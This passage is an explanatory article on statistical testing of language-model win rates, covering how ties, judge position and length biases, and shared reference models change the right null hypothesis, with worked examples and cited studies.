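# Choosing the right null hypothesis when comparing models by pairwise win rates

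## What is a pairwise win rate, and what does a test against 50% assume?

A pairwise win rate compares two language models on tasks that have no single right answer, such as drafting a letter or explaining a medical result. Both models answer the same prompts, and a judge picks the better answer to each. Suppose a new model, the candidate, wins 560 of 1,000 comparisons with an existing model, the reference, and loses the other 440. Its win rate is 56%. To find out whether the candidate is better or just had a lucky run of prompts, people usually test the 56% against 50%, the share of heads a fair coin gives in the long run.

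### From prompts to a percentage

In a single comparison, an evaluator sends one prompt to both models and collects the two answers. The judge sees the prompt and the answers, labeled A and B without the models' names, and returns a verdict of A, B or tie. The evaluator then looks up which model wrote the winning answer and adds one to that model's count.

The judge may be a person, as on Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors type a prompt, read the answers of two anonymous models and vote. More often, the judge is another language model following written instructions, because this is cheap. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) prints a typical set, which tells the model to compare the responses on overall quality, helpfulness, correctness and completeness and to return exactly one label. The wording matters enough that Wei, He and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic Evaluation of LLM-as-a-Judge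 in LLM Alignment Tasks*, define a judge as a particular model together with a particular prompt template, so the same model with rewritten instructions counts as a different judge.

AlpacaEval, a widely used automated benchmark, calculates the win rate slightly differently. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes the benchmark as having 805 fixed instructions, a fixed reference model and a language model as judge, with the two answers shown in random order. The judge outputs a probability that it prefers the candidate's answer, rather than just picking a winner, and the win rate is the average of those probabilities.

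With plain verdicts and no ties, the win rate is wins divided by comparisons. Ties call for a decision. The commonest convention gives each side half a win:

win rate = (wins + ½ × ties) / comparisons

*Organizing, Orchestrating, and Benchmarking Agent Skills at Ecosystem Scale* (2026) follows this rule, adding 0.5 to both models' totals whenever its judge cannot separate them. The alternative is to drop the ties and divide wins by wins plus losses. In a variant of the running example with 480 wins, 160 ties and 360 losses, half-wins give (480 + 80) / 1,000 = 56%, while dropping the ties gives 480 / 840 = 57.1%. The half-win figure's distance from 50% is always the other figure's distance multiplied by the share of comparisons that did not end in a tie. Here that is 0.84 × 7.1 points, or 6 points.

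Two papers can report different win rates from identical verdicts if they count ties differently, and the gap grows with the number of ties. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, looked at pairs of models on Chatbot Arena with at least 200 decisive votes and found a median tie rate of 11.4%. The median was 21.1% among the closest pairs, those within ten points of an even split, where readers most need to know how the evaluator counted ties.

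The choice makes less difference to the test than to the headline number. Bashari, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *General Synthetic-Powered Inference*, set out the argument for dropping ties. Each comparison ends in a win, a tie or a loss, with some fixed probability of each. Once the number of ties is known, the wins among the remaining comparisons follow a binomial distribution, the distribution of heads in a series of coin tosses, with success probability

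P(win) / (P(win) + P(loss))

If wins and losses are equally probable, a non-tied comparison has a one-half chance of being a win, however common ties are. An evaluator can therefore drop the ties and run an ordinary binomial test on the rest, which is known as the sign test. Counting each tie as half a win gives the same result if the evaluator calculates the variance correctly. In the variant with 160 ties, both methods put the result 4.14 standard errors from 50%. Entering "560 wins out of 1,000" as though there had been no ties wrongly gives 3.79, because it overstates the noise by treating half-wins as if they varied as much as full wins and losses.

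### The test, worked through

A null hypothesis is the statement that a significance test could reject. Here it is that the judge would prefer the candidate exactly 50% of the time (the null value) over an unlimited supply of similar prompts.

Even if that were true, 1,000 comparisons would seldom produce exactly 500 wins. The count scatters around 500 with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 16 wins. The observed 560 is 60 wins too many, which is a long way out on that scale. In terms of rates:

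z = (0.56 − 0.50) / √(0.50 × 0.50 / 1,000) = 0.06 / 0.0158 = 3.79

The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least this far from the null value, in either direction, if the null hypothesis and every other assumption behind the calculation were true. For z = 3.79 it is about 0.00015. (The exact binomial test, which adds up the probabilities of the counts themselves instead of approximating them with a normal curve, gives about 0.00017.) By convention, researchers reject the null hypothesis when the p-value is at or below 0.05, and this one is far below that.

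The calculation that gives 0.00015 assumes the null hypothesis that the two models are equal, so 0.00015 can't be the probability that they are equal. Reading it that way is a very common error. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found widespread misreadings in every group, including trained researchers.

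The 0.05 cut-off sets the false positive rate, which is how often the test rejects a true null hypothesis. If the judge favoured each side half the time, an evaluator who ran many comparisons would find a "significant" difference in about 5% of them. This 5% is not the chance that a particular rejection is wrong.

A confidence interval drops the focus on a single null value and gives the range of win rates that fit the data reasonably well. For the running example the 95% interval is

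0.56 ± 1.96 × √(0.56 × 0.44 / 1,000)

or 52.9% to 59.1%. If evaluators built intervals this way again and again, and the assumptions held, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. Nobody has to choose a null value to compute it, which makes it handy when the null value is in dispute: 50% lies outside this interval, while 53% lies just inside.

Power is the probability that the test rejects the null hypothesis when the truth differs from it by some stated amount. Lee gives a rule of thumb for the number of decisive judgments that 90% power requires at the usual cut-off:

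n ≈ 2.63 / (true win rate − 0.5)²

For a true win rate of 56%, that comes to about 731 comparisons, so 1,000 is more than enough. With only 100, the test would reach significance about one time in five. Halving the win rate's distance from 50% quadruples the number of comparisons needed. When models are close or comparisons are few, Lee advises reading a failure to reject as a sign of too few comparisons, not as evidence that the models are equivalent.

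All of these figures assume that the comparisons are independent. That is reasonable on Chatbot Arena, where Lee found that almost every vote on a given pair of models came from a different prompt, and where allowing for correlation within prompts barely changed the standard errors. Ten verdicts on each of 100 prompts provide less information than one verdict on each of 1,000 prompts, so the plain binomial test would overstate the evidence.

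### What researchers take 50% to mean

*What If Chain-of-Thought Is Not Enough?* (Jansen, 2026) is an example of standard practice. Jansen fine-tuned Qwen3.5 models of several sizes to reason through explicit questions, options and criteria, then compared them with the original models on 100 questions, using Gemini Flash Lite 3.1 as the judge. Jansen ran an exact two-sided binomial test on each pairing. The null hypothesis was a preference probability of 0.5, which Jansen equates with "equal performance".

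The largest fine-tuned model beat its own base model 61 times out of 100, which Jansen reports as a significant advantage. The result is barely significant, as 61 is the smallest count out of 100 that passes an exact test at the 0.05 level. Two smaller fine-tuned models won 53 and 49 times against the largest base model, and Jansen describes these results as compatible with equal performance. With 100 questions, they are also compatible with a wide range of other win rates. The 95% interval around 53 wins runs from roughly 43% to 63%.

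This design is not unusual. *SFT-TA* (2025), a study of language-model agents that sort text into themes, also tests its win counts against a probability of 0.5. Its test is one-sided, checking only whether the win rate is above chance.

*Spec2Game* (2026) also uses a null of 50%, but to test whether a Qwen judge favours computer games written by a Qwen model over games written by GPT-5.6 Terra, a model from another developer. The wins did not deviate significantly from a 1:1 split (p = 1.000 with one judge and 0.701 with another), and the paper reports no systematic favouritism. In Jansen's test, a departure from 50% counts as evidence about the models, assuming the judge is fair. Here it would have counted as evidence about the judge, which makes sense only if the games were about equally good. A win rate alone cannot show whether a departure from 50% comes from the models or the judge.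 *Spec2Game* also checks the Qwen judge's rankings against those of an independent judge.

### The assumption about the judge

The binomial test examines whether the judge prefers the two models equally often. Using the result to claim that one model is better also requires assuming that the judge would split its votes evenly between two equally good models.

That step is safe in some settings. Bashari and colleagues compared reasoning models on competition mathematics, where a model wins a problem by getting it right when the other gets it wrong. The difference between the two models' shares of wins therefore equals the difference between their accuracies. If the models are equally accurate, they have the same expected number of wins, so the right null value is 50% of the problems that only one of them gets right.

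This identity does not hold when the winner is whichever answer a judge prefers. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) states formally that a raw win rate estimates how often this judge prefers the candidate, which may differ from how often people would. Three biases in particular can cause such a difference. Position bias is a tendency to prefer an answer because it comes first or second. Length bias is a tendency to prefer the longer answer when its content is no better. Style bias is a tendency to prefer a certain format or tone, such as bullet points or a confident manner, again when the content is no better. Any of them can move a win rate away from 50% without a difference in quality, and the shift can exceed the six points at issue in the running example.

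Two equally good models can have a win rate other than 50% if they write differently and the judge prefers one style. A model compared with itself should score 50%, since both sides have the same habits of length and format. Dubois and colleagues list this among the properties that any corrected version of AlpacaEval should keep, but it doesn't establish 50% as the right null value for comparing two different models.

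Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) stress in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that a p-value tests every assumption behind its calculation at once, and that a very small one does not tell us which assumption is wrong. A p-value of 0.00015 is good evidence that this judge, on prompts like these, does not behave like a fair coin. The candidate may be better, or the judge may favour something the candidate happens to do.

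Collecting more data does not remove a judge's bias, because extra comparisons reduce only the random noise. Suppose a judge would give the candidate 53% of the votes even if the two models were equally good. With 1,000 comparisons, a test against 50% would declare a difference about 47% of the time, although the evaluator believes the false positive rate is 5%. With 10,000 comparisons, it would declare a difference almost always.

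As Greenland and colleagues point out, a test can take any value as its hypothesis, not just 50%, and changing the value in the formula for z is trivial. Against a null value of 53%, the same 560 wins give z = 1.90 and a p-value of 0.057, just short of significance. Against 55%, they give z = 0.64 and a p-value of about 0.5, which is no evidence that the true win rate differs from 55%. The conclusion about the candidate therefore depends on a number that most evaluators never consciously choose.

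## What can "no difference" mean, and which null follows?

Evaluators who say that two models do not differ may mean any of three things. The first is identical behavior, where the models give the same answers with the same probabilities. The second is no net preference, where the judge favors each model equally often over the whole set of prompts. The third is equal quality, where the answers are equally good by some standard other than the judge's vote, such as the number of factual errors. Identical behavior and no net preference both give a null value of 50%, although rejecting them means different things. Equal quality can give almost any null value.

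### Identical behavior

Suppose a company moves a model to cheaper hardware and wants to know whether the model's answers have changed. The old installation is the reference and the new one is the candidate. If nothing has changed, both draw their answers to each prompt from the same probability distribution. The expected win rate is then exactly 50%, whatever biases the judge has, provided that a coin toss decides which answer the judge sees first.

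To see why, take a single prompt. Let h(a, b) be the probability that the judge picks the answer shown first when a comes first and b second, counting a tie as half. The function h can be anything. The judge may love bullet points, or pick the first answer nine times in ten. If the candidate has written y and the reference z, the candidate's expected score after the coin toss is

s(y, z) = ½ h(y, z) + ½ [1 − h(z, y)]

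If the candidate had written z and the reference y, the score would be

s(z, y) = ½ h(z, y) + ½ [1 − h(y, z)]

Because the models share a distribution of answers to this prompt, each pair of answers is as likely as the same pair swapped between the models. A model's scores in the two cases add up to 1, so they average ½. Its win rate is therefore 50% on this prompt, and the same argument applies to every other prompt.

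The coin toss is needed because a judge may favor one position. If a judge picks the first answer 60% of the time regardless of content, a candidate that always comes first will have an expected win rate of 60% against an identical model. Randomizing the order changes this to ½ × 60% + ½ × 40% = 50%. Judging each pair in both orders has the same effect.

With random order, rejecting a 50% null shows that the models differ in something the judge responds to, but not that one is better. Dubois and colleagues compared AlpacaEval's reference model with itself, changing only its instructions. When told to answer in as much detail as possible, the model won 64.3% of the time against its own standard answers. When told to be as concise as possible while still giving all the necessary information, it won 22.9%. With 805 prompts, both results are at least eight standard errors from 50%, even though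 the same model wrote all the answers. The detailed answers may have been a little more helpful, or the judge may just have favored longer answers.

Hardly anyone believes that two models from different developers behave identically, so we learn little by rejecting that hypothesis. Failing to reject it is also weak evidence that they do, because a judge who votes at random gives any two models a 50% win rate on average.

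### No net preference across prompts

Two models can behave very differently and still have a win rate of 50% against each other. Suppose a candidate always wins on 500 coding prompts and always loses on 500 creative writing prompts. Its average win rate is 50%, so the null hypothesis of no net preference is true, even though anyone choosing between the models would want to know about the difference.

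It is true only for that mix of prompts, though. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) reports that Arena-Hard v2.0, a popular benchmark, has 500 technical queries and 250 creative writing queries. The same candidate would score 66.7% on that benchmark. Rejecting the null of no net preference supports the claim that this judge prefers the candidate on balance for prompts mixed in these proportions.

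If two models behave identically, the expected win rate is 50% on every prompt as well as overall. An evaluator can test this stronger claim by repeating prompts. Suppose both models answer each prompt ten times independently, and the judge compares the ten pairs in random order. If the models behave identically, the candidate's wins per prompt average 5, with a variance of 2.5. In the divided example, the candidate wins either all 10 comparisons or none on each prompt, which gives a variance of 25. The overall win rate is 50% in both cases, so the evaluator needs the variance across prompts to distinguish them.

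The spread also affects the ordinary binomial test. If an evaluator draws 1,000 prompts at random from a large pool where the candidate always wins on half the prompts and always loses on the other half, the number of wins has a standard deviation of about 16, and the test works as usual. If the set of 1,000 prompts is fixed, the variance of the number of wins is the sum of p(1 − p) over the prompts, where p is the candidate's chance of winning on each one. If that set has the same even split, every p is 0 or 1, so the candidate wins 500 times in every run, and the binomial test rejects a true null less often than its nominal 5%.

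### Equal quality by an outside standard

Most readers of a win rate want to know about quality. Suppose the evaluator cares about accuracy, and fact-checkers find equally many errors in the two models' answers. The null value is then the win rate that the evaluator's judge would give two equally accurate models, and calculating it requires some account of how the judge votes.

The usual account uses the logit, or log-odds, of a win:

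logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

The logit is 0 at 50%, positive above and negative below. In the Bradley–Terry model, the standard way to turn pairwise results into ratings, the logit of one item beating another is the difference between their strengths. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, collect the many arguments that lead to this form. Evaluators of language models extend it by adding terms for the judge's other tastes:

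logit P(candidate wins) = quality difference + position effect + length effect + style effect

Each term is positive when it favors the candidate, and the position effect changes sign when the two answers are swapped. Published versions include different terms. Dubois and colleagues include terms for length and instruction difficulty. *Does style matter?* (2024), by LMSYS, the group that started Chatbot Arena, includes terms for length, headers, bold text and lists. *DSArena* (2026), which ranks language models as data analysts, includes a term for position.

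Setting the quality difference to zero gives the null value. If b is the sum of the remaining effects, then

null value = 1 / (1 + e^(−b))

Suppose the judge has no position or style bias and the length effect is 0.24. Then the null value is 1 / (1 + e^(−0.24)) = 56%. This accounts for the whole of the running example: 560 wins in 1,000 is what two equally good models would produce if the candidate wrote longer answers and the judge liked length this much. (Near 50%, every 0.04 on the logit scale is worth about one percentage point.)

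An effect of 0.24 is realistic. LMSYS fitted its formula to Chatbot Arena votes and found a length coefficient of 0.249. This is the effect of an answer being one standard deviation longer, with the length difference measured as a share of the two answers' combined length. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) fitted the same kind of formula to votes on chat models trained by ten AI agents. The coefficient was 0.169 in the first round of voting and 0.394 in the second, after the agents had retrained their models. The table shows how these coefficients would change the running example if the candidate's answers were one standard deviation longer on every prompt.

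| Source of the length effect | Length effect | Null value | z for 560 wins in 1,000 | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None assumed | 0 | 50.0% | 3.79 | 0.00015 |
| Huang and colleagues, first round | 0.169 | 54.2% | 1.13 | 0.26 |
| LMSYS | 0.249 | 56.2% | −0.12 | 0.90 |
| Huang and colleagues, second round | 0.394 | 59.7% | −2.40 | 0.016 |

Depending on the null value, the same 560 wins can be strong evidence that the candidate is better, no evidence either way, or fair evidence that it is worse. The estimates are also uncertain. The 95% interval for the first-round figure runs from −0.036 to 0.370, so it is consistent with no length effect. Rejecting an equal-quality null supports the claim that the candidate is better by the chosen standard, but uncertainty about the null value weakens that support.

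"Equally good" also needs a qualifier, because equality on every prompt and equality on average give different null values. If the length effect stays at 0.24 but the candidate is better by 2 on the logit scale on half the prompts and worse by 2 on the other half, its win rates on the two halves are 90.4% and 14.7%. These average 52.5%, compared with 56% when the models are equal on every prompt. The average is lower because a small bias rarely changes the verdict when one answer is clearly better. An evaluator who takes the 56% from near-equal pairs and applies it to models that are each much better on different prompts will set the null too high.

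The quality term also has a weakness, because it absorbs everything the formula leaves out. If the judge also favors a confident tone and the formula has no term for tone, a confident model will appear to have higher quality. Length and quality are also hard to separate when one model always writes long answers and the other never does. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that estimating the length effect soundly requires some long and some short answers from every model, and that AlpacaEval does not check for this.

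### When the judge's preference is the target

Someone who runs a consumer chatbot may care only about which model people prefer, not about an outside standard. If customers choose longer answers because they like them, length is part of what makes the product good, and adjusting for it would remove some of that quality from the comparison. The right null hypothesis is then no net preference, which means a win rate of 50%. LMSYS adjusts for style but acknowledges that human preference depends on how a model says something as well as on what it says.

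Voting data alone cannot settle whether style is a bias or a merit. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analyzed 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, a French government website where people compare anonymous models. Each standard deviation increase in bold text was associated with 19% higher odds of winning, after controlling for other formatting and for which model wrote the answer. Zilinskas and colleagues conclude that voters may be swayed by the bold text itself, or better answers may simply have clearer structure. They also checked whether adjusting for formatting brings the ranking closer to seven benchmarks of capability. Agreement fell slightly on all seven, though none of the drops was statistically clear. These results don't support assuming that an adjusted ranking is closer to real quality.

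The choice of null can change which model counts as the winner. Huang and colleagues included NVIDIA's chat model in their arena. In a late round of direct comparisons with the model that GPT-6 Astra had trained, it won 39 of 65, lost 18 and had no winner in the other eight. A sign test on the 57 decisive votes rejects a 50% win rate (p ≈ 0.008). When Huang and colleagues adjusted the ratings for length and formatting, the two models were about level, with the Astra-trained one 7 points ahead overall and in front in only 58% of resampled datasets. The two results are not perfectly comparable, because the ratings draw on many other votes and leave out comparisons that used web search. People preferred NVIDIA's model, but the adjusted ratings give no good reason to think they would have preferred it if both models had written in the same style.

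The argument for a 50% null is sound when the judge represents the people whose preferences matter, but a language model judge is rarely the customer. Even when real users vote, position bias is never part of what the comparison should measure, because users of the finished product see one answer, not two side by side.

### Comparing two candidates through a shared reference

Many benchmarks compare each model with one fixed reference instead of comparing the models directly, then rank them by win rate. Suppose models X and Y have win rates of 62% and 58% against the same reference on the same 1,000 prompts. The null hypothesis for comparing X with Y is that their win rates against the reference are equal, not that either is 50%.

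If X and Y behave identically, the expected difference between their win rates against a reference is zero. This holds for any reference, even if the judge favors the first position, as long as both are compared with the reference under the same conditions. If X and Y are only equal in quality, biases that affect both alike still mostly cancel, but a bias that helps only one does not. For example, if the judge favors longer answers and X writes longer answers than Y, the expected difference under this null may be above zero.

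The variance should come from differences on individual prompts, because X and Y answered the same ones and tend to find the same ones hard. For each prompt, the evaluator subtracts Y's score from X's. With no ties, the result is 1 if only X beat the reference, −1 if only Y did, and 0 if both won or both lost. The average of these differences is 0.04, and its standard error is

√[(share of prompts with different results − 0.04²) / 1,000]

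Suppose only X beats the reference on 170 prompts, only Y does on 130, both do on 450 and neither does on 250. The results differ on 30% of prompts, so the standard error is 1.73 points, z is 2.32 and the p-value is about 0.02. Treating the 62% and 58% win rates as two unrelated samples would give a standard error of 2.19 points and a p-value of about 0.07.

Only the prompts with different results carry information about which candidate is stronger, and there may be few of them. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tried 22 models as the reference on Arena-Hard v2.0, using five language models as judges and about 866,000 comparisons. The judges also recorded whether a win was slight or clear, and the researchers counted a prompt as informative if two models' verdicts against the reference differed in any way. When the reference was o3, the strongest model in the set, 45% of prompts were informative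 on average, because o3 beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts. The best reference was o3 Mini, with 61%. The researchers calculated that detecting a 55–45 split among informative prompts, with 80% power and a one-sided test, requires 617 such prompts. Getting that many would take about 1,000 prompts in total with o3 Mini and nearly 1,400 with o3, but the benchmark has 750.

### Why this does not settle the head-to-head result

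Even if X is certain to have a higher win rate than Y against the reference, X may not beat Y head-to-head. Inferring the head-to-head win rate from the win rates against the reference requires an extra assumption. The standard one is what Hamilton and colleagues call transitivity of odds, under which the odds of X beating Y equal the odds of X beating the reference multiplied by the odds of the reference beating Y. In the example, this gives (0.62 / 0.38) × (0.42 / 0.58) = 1.18, or a head-to-head win rate of 54.2%.

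The verdicts themselves allow far more than that. If the judge ranks the three answers consistently on every prompt, X must beat Y on the 170 prompts where only X beat the reference, and lose on the 130 where only Y did. Either could be better on the other 700, where both won or both lost. X's head-to-head win rate against Y could therefore be anywhere from 17% to 87%.

Even when the models are ranked consistently on each prompt, their overall win rates can form a cycle. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) uses the classic example, the Condorcet paradox. If a third of the rankings, from best to worst, are A, B, C, a third are B, C, A and a third are C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each two-thirds of the time. The paradox is normally about voters, but the arithmetic is the same for prompts.

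A judge may also be inconsistent on a single prompt. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 20 models on AlpacaEval, using two judges that are now old, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo. Each judge saw every pair twice in each order. Xu and colleagues averaged the resulting probabilities and treated anything between 47.5% and 52.5% as a tie. For four trios of models, they then counted the prompts on which the three verdicts were inconsistent, for example because A beat B and B beat C but A did not beat C. With GPT-4-Turbo, this happened on 4.0% to 8.5% of prompts, depending on the trio, and was most common when all three models were close in strength. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, it happened on 21% to 23%.

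Ties account for much of this. When Xu and colleagues removed the tie band, the shares fell to between 0.2% and 2.9% for both judges, so outright cycles on a prompt were rare. The win rates over all prompts contained no cycles among the 20 models. One cycle did appear when they used one judgment per pair in random order. Qwen1.5-72B-Chat beat Yi-34B-Chat, Yi-34B-Chat beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5-72B-Chat.

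The win rates were less consistent in size than in direction. GPT-4-Turbo, as a contestant, scored 50% against GPT-4o, which scored 68% against Claude 3 Opus. If odds were transitive, GPT-4-Turbo would score 68% against Claude 3 Opus, but it scored 72%. On 805 prompts, that four-point gap is only about one and a half standard errors if the three win rates are treated as independent, so this case by itself is weak evidence of intransitivity. Xu and colleagues also used each of the 20 models in turn as the reference, and only 20% of models kept the same rank throughout. Some of the rank changes must be noise among closely matched models, and their analysis does not separate that noise from real intransitivity.

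Later work suggests that noise does not fully explain intransitivity. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) compares language models' choices with what sampling noise around a single ranking would produce. It finds significantly more intransitivity in every combination of model and dataset, even after controlling for order and prompt wording. In a sample of human votes from Chatbot Arena, *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) finds that GPT-4 beat every other selected model more than half the time, but that the full set of preferences did not form a consistent order.

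Don-Yehiya and colleagues accept that judges are inconsistent on single prompts, but argue that averaging over hundreds of prompts makes a shared reference good enough for ranking many models. Their results partly support this. With DeepSeek-V3 as judge, rankings based on a shared reference had a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.82 to 0.96 with the ranking from all possible pairs. Even with a high correlation over 22 models, a particular pair can be in the wrong order, especially when the two are close. For two or three models, they recommend comparing every pair directly, which for two models takes half as many judgments as comparing each with a reference.

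## Does showing the answers in both orders make 50% the right null?

Showing the answers in both orders makes 50% the right null if position is the judge's only bias. When the judge compares every pair of answers in both orders, two equally good models have an expected win rate of exactly 50%, however strongly the judge favors one position. Position bias still pulls the win rates of unequal models towards 50% and changes how much evidence the verdicts provide. Swapping the order doesn't remove biases about length or style, because an answer's length and style are the same in either position.

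### How strongly recent judges favor a position

To measure position bias, researchers show a judge the same two answers in both orders. If the judge picks the same position both times, its preferred answer has changed, which researchers call a flip.

Lech Mazur (2026) ran this test in April on pairs of stories that were lightly edited versions of each other. *Ingest*, a catalog entry for the benchmark, lists 193 pairs and 10,422 answers, which works out to 27 judges. On average, the judges picked the story they saw first 63% of the time. The median judge flipped on 45% of the pairs where it stated a clear preference, and the worst, GPT-5.4, flipped on 66%.

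A flip can also be noise. A judge that chose at random would flip on half of all pairs without favoring either position. A judge with both of Mazur's headline figures, 63% first-position picks and 45% flips, and no ties must pick the story shown first in both orders on 35.5% of pairs and the story shown second in both orders on 9.5%. Most of its flips therefore favor the first position, but some are probably random. A flip rate well above 50%, like GPT-5.4's, can't be noise alone. Shi, Ma and colleagues (*Judging the Judges*, 2025) also measured how stable verdicts are when a judge repeats the same comparison. After more than 150,000 evaluations with 15 judges, they concluded that position bias is not due to chance.

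*The Coin Flip Judge?* uses "flip rate" differently, to mean the share of repeated trials on a question that disagree with the majority verdict. It measures position bias as the share of questions on which the answer shown first wins the majority vote, and the paper gives about 0.5 as the expected value for an unbiased judge. That holds only if the first answer is better about as often as the second. If one model always comes first, the measure combines the judge's bias with the difference between the models.

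Shi and colleagues found that position bias depends strongly on the quality gap between the two answers. This may help explain why Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, got lower flip rates than Mazur. They tested eight judges on LLMBar, a set of 419 deliberately tricky pairs in which one answer is known to be better. The smallest judge, Qwen3-1.7B, flipped on 32% of pairs, while the four MiniMax models flipped on 11.7% to 14.7%. Judges that were more accurate on LLMBar flipped less (correlation −0.957), but even the accurate ones flipped on more than a tenth of pairs.

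The wording and layout of the judge's prompt can reverse the bias. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four judges each compare 1,200 pairs of similar-length summaries of 200 news articles. When the judges had to pick a winner, swapping the order changed the verdict for 24% of pairs with GPT-OSS-120b, the lowest rate, and 53% with DeepSeek-V3.1, the highest. The researchers also varied whether the article came before or after the two summaries. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favored whichever summary was next to the article. With the article first, DeepSeek-V3.1 picked the first summary in both orders 52 times as often as it picked the second in both, so it chose the first summary about 75% of the time overall. With the article last, it favored the second summary.

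Other results from 2026 are similar or worse. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which compares answers that contain advertising, reports an average swap error of 31.4% across eight judges and 24.4% for the best of them. Its swap error includes cases where a tie in one order became a preference in the other. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini, now an old model, flipped on 78.7% of pairs in one set of long texts. Judges also differ in the direction of their bias. *BayesJudge* (2026) estimates a strong preference for the second answer in Claude Haiku 4.5 and almost no position bias in DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

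An evaluator therefore has to measure the position effect with the same judge and prompt template used in the comparison, on similar answers, rather than take it from someone else's benchmark.

### The null value when one model always comes first

If a judge picks the first of two equally good answers 63% of the time, the null value is 63% for a candidate that always comes first and 37% for one that always comes second.

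Testing against 50% can then give the wrong winner. Suppose the candidate is slightly better than the reference, and wins 69% of comparisons when it comes first and 43% when it comes second. An evaluator who always puts it second sees 430 wins in 1,000. Against 50%, this gives z = −4.4, which looks like strong evidence that the candidate is worse. Against the correct null value of 37%, it gives z = 3.9 in the candidate's favor. An evaluator who always puts the candidate first sees 690 wins. Against 50%, this gives z = 12.0, which correctly favors the candidate but greatly overstates the evidence. Against the correct null value of 63%, z is again 3.9.

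Statisticians met this problem long before language models, in taste tests where people lean towards the first sample and in sports where teams tend to win at home. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, set out the standard solution, which Davidson and Beaver proposed in 1977. It adds one number, γ, to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(i beats j when i comes first) = γπᵢ / (γπᵢ + πⱼ)

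Here πᵢ and πⱼ are the strengths of the two competitors and γ is the advantage of coming first. If γ is 1, the judge has no position bias. If γ is 1.7, the first of two equal answers wins 63% of the time. On the logit scale the formula becomes

logit P(i beats j when i comes first) = (ln πᵢ − ln πⱼ) + ln γ

so ln γ is the position effect, and the model is an ordinary logistic regression with a term for order. With only two models, the evaluator can solve it by hand from the candidate's win rates in the two positions:

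quality difference = ½ [logit(win rate when first) + logit(win rate when second)]

position effect = ½ [logit(win rate when first) − logit(win rate when second)]

For win rates of 69% and 43%, the logits are 0.80 and −0.28. The quality difference is 0.26 and the position effect is 0.54. A judge with no position bias would give this candidate 56.4% of the votes.

The calculation needs data from both orders. If the candidate always comes first, every verdict depends on the sum of the quality difference and the position effect, and no amount of data can separate the two. *DIAL* (2026), which uses this family of models to correct language model judges, likewise describes identification as a property of the comparison design. The estimate also fails if the judge picks the first answer every time, because the best-fitting γ is then infinite and the verdicts contain no information about quality.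 Butler and Whelan give algorithms for detecting such cases, which standard software may report only as a failure to converge.

The judge's overall first-pick rate can serve as the null value without the model when most answers are close in quality. Otherwise, it is too close to 50%. A judge with a position effect of 2 picks the first of two equal answers 88% of the time. If one answer in every pair is better by 2 and is shown first in half the comparisons, the same judge's first-pick rate is only 74%, because the quality gap cancels the position effect whenever the better answer comes second.

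A single position effect also may not suit every pair. *Fragile Preferences* (2025) had language models compare résumés and found that they favored the first option when all the options were good and later options when quality was lower. An evaluator who estimates γ on good answers and applies it to poor ones could therefore correct in the wrong direction. In chess, strong players may make better use of the advantage of playing white, so Glickman (2025), in *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects*, lets the order effect vary with the average strength of the two players. The evidence for this from 11,802 decisive games by masters was suggestive at best.

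### Averaging the two orders

Judging every pair in both orders removes the need to know the position effect. If the two answers are equally good and coming first helps either one equally, the candidate's chances of winning in the two positions, such as 63% and 37%, average 50%. This holds even if the effect differs from prompt to prompt, as in *Fragile Preferences*.

That condition can fail when one answer gains more than the other from coming first. Butler and Whelan describe a version of the model in which each team has its own home advantage. Suppose two answers are equal when neither benefits from coming first, but coming first adds 1.0 on the logit scale for the candidate and only 0.5 for the reference, perhaps because the candidate opens with a strong summary. The candidate then wins 73.1% of the time when first and 37.8% when second, which average 55.4%. Swapping the order does not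 remove the extra 5.4 points, and whether they count as bias or quality depends on what the evaluator means by "equally good".

When one model is better, averaging understates the gap. The table shows the win rates of a candidate with a quality advantage of 0.5.

| Position effect | First-pick rate for equal answers | Candidate first | Candidate second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 62.2% | 62.2% | 62.2% |
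| 0.54 | 63% | 73.9% | 49.0% | 61.4% |
| 1 | 73% | 81.8% | 37.8% | 59.8% |
| 2 | 88% | 92.4% | 18.2% | 55.3% |
| 3 | 95% | 97.1% | 7.6% | 52.3% |

At the average level of bias in Mazur's benchmark, the loss is less than one percentage point. With a position effect of 2, it is seven points, because position decides most verdicts and quality changes only a few. The bias doesn't affect the false positive rate, since equal models still average 50%, but it makes real differences harder to detect. A strongly biased judge makes almost any two models look alike, so a win rate close to 50% after swapping is poor evidence that the models are equally good.

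Reducing the bias is therefore worthwhile even when averaging would cancel it. Zarei and colleagues let their judges answer "equal" and had them reflect on the summaries criterion by criterion. Together, these changes cut the share of pairs with conflicting verdicts by 44% to 65% in all eight combinations of judge and layout. They counted a preference in one order and "equal" in the other as a conflict, so the drop does not come simply from relabeling flips as ties. The judges became more consistent, but Zarei and colleagues did not check the verdicts against human preferences.

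### Testing prompts instead of verdicts

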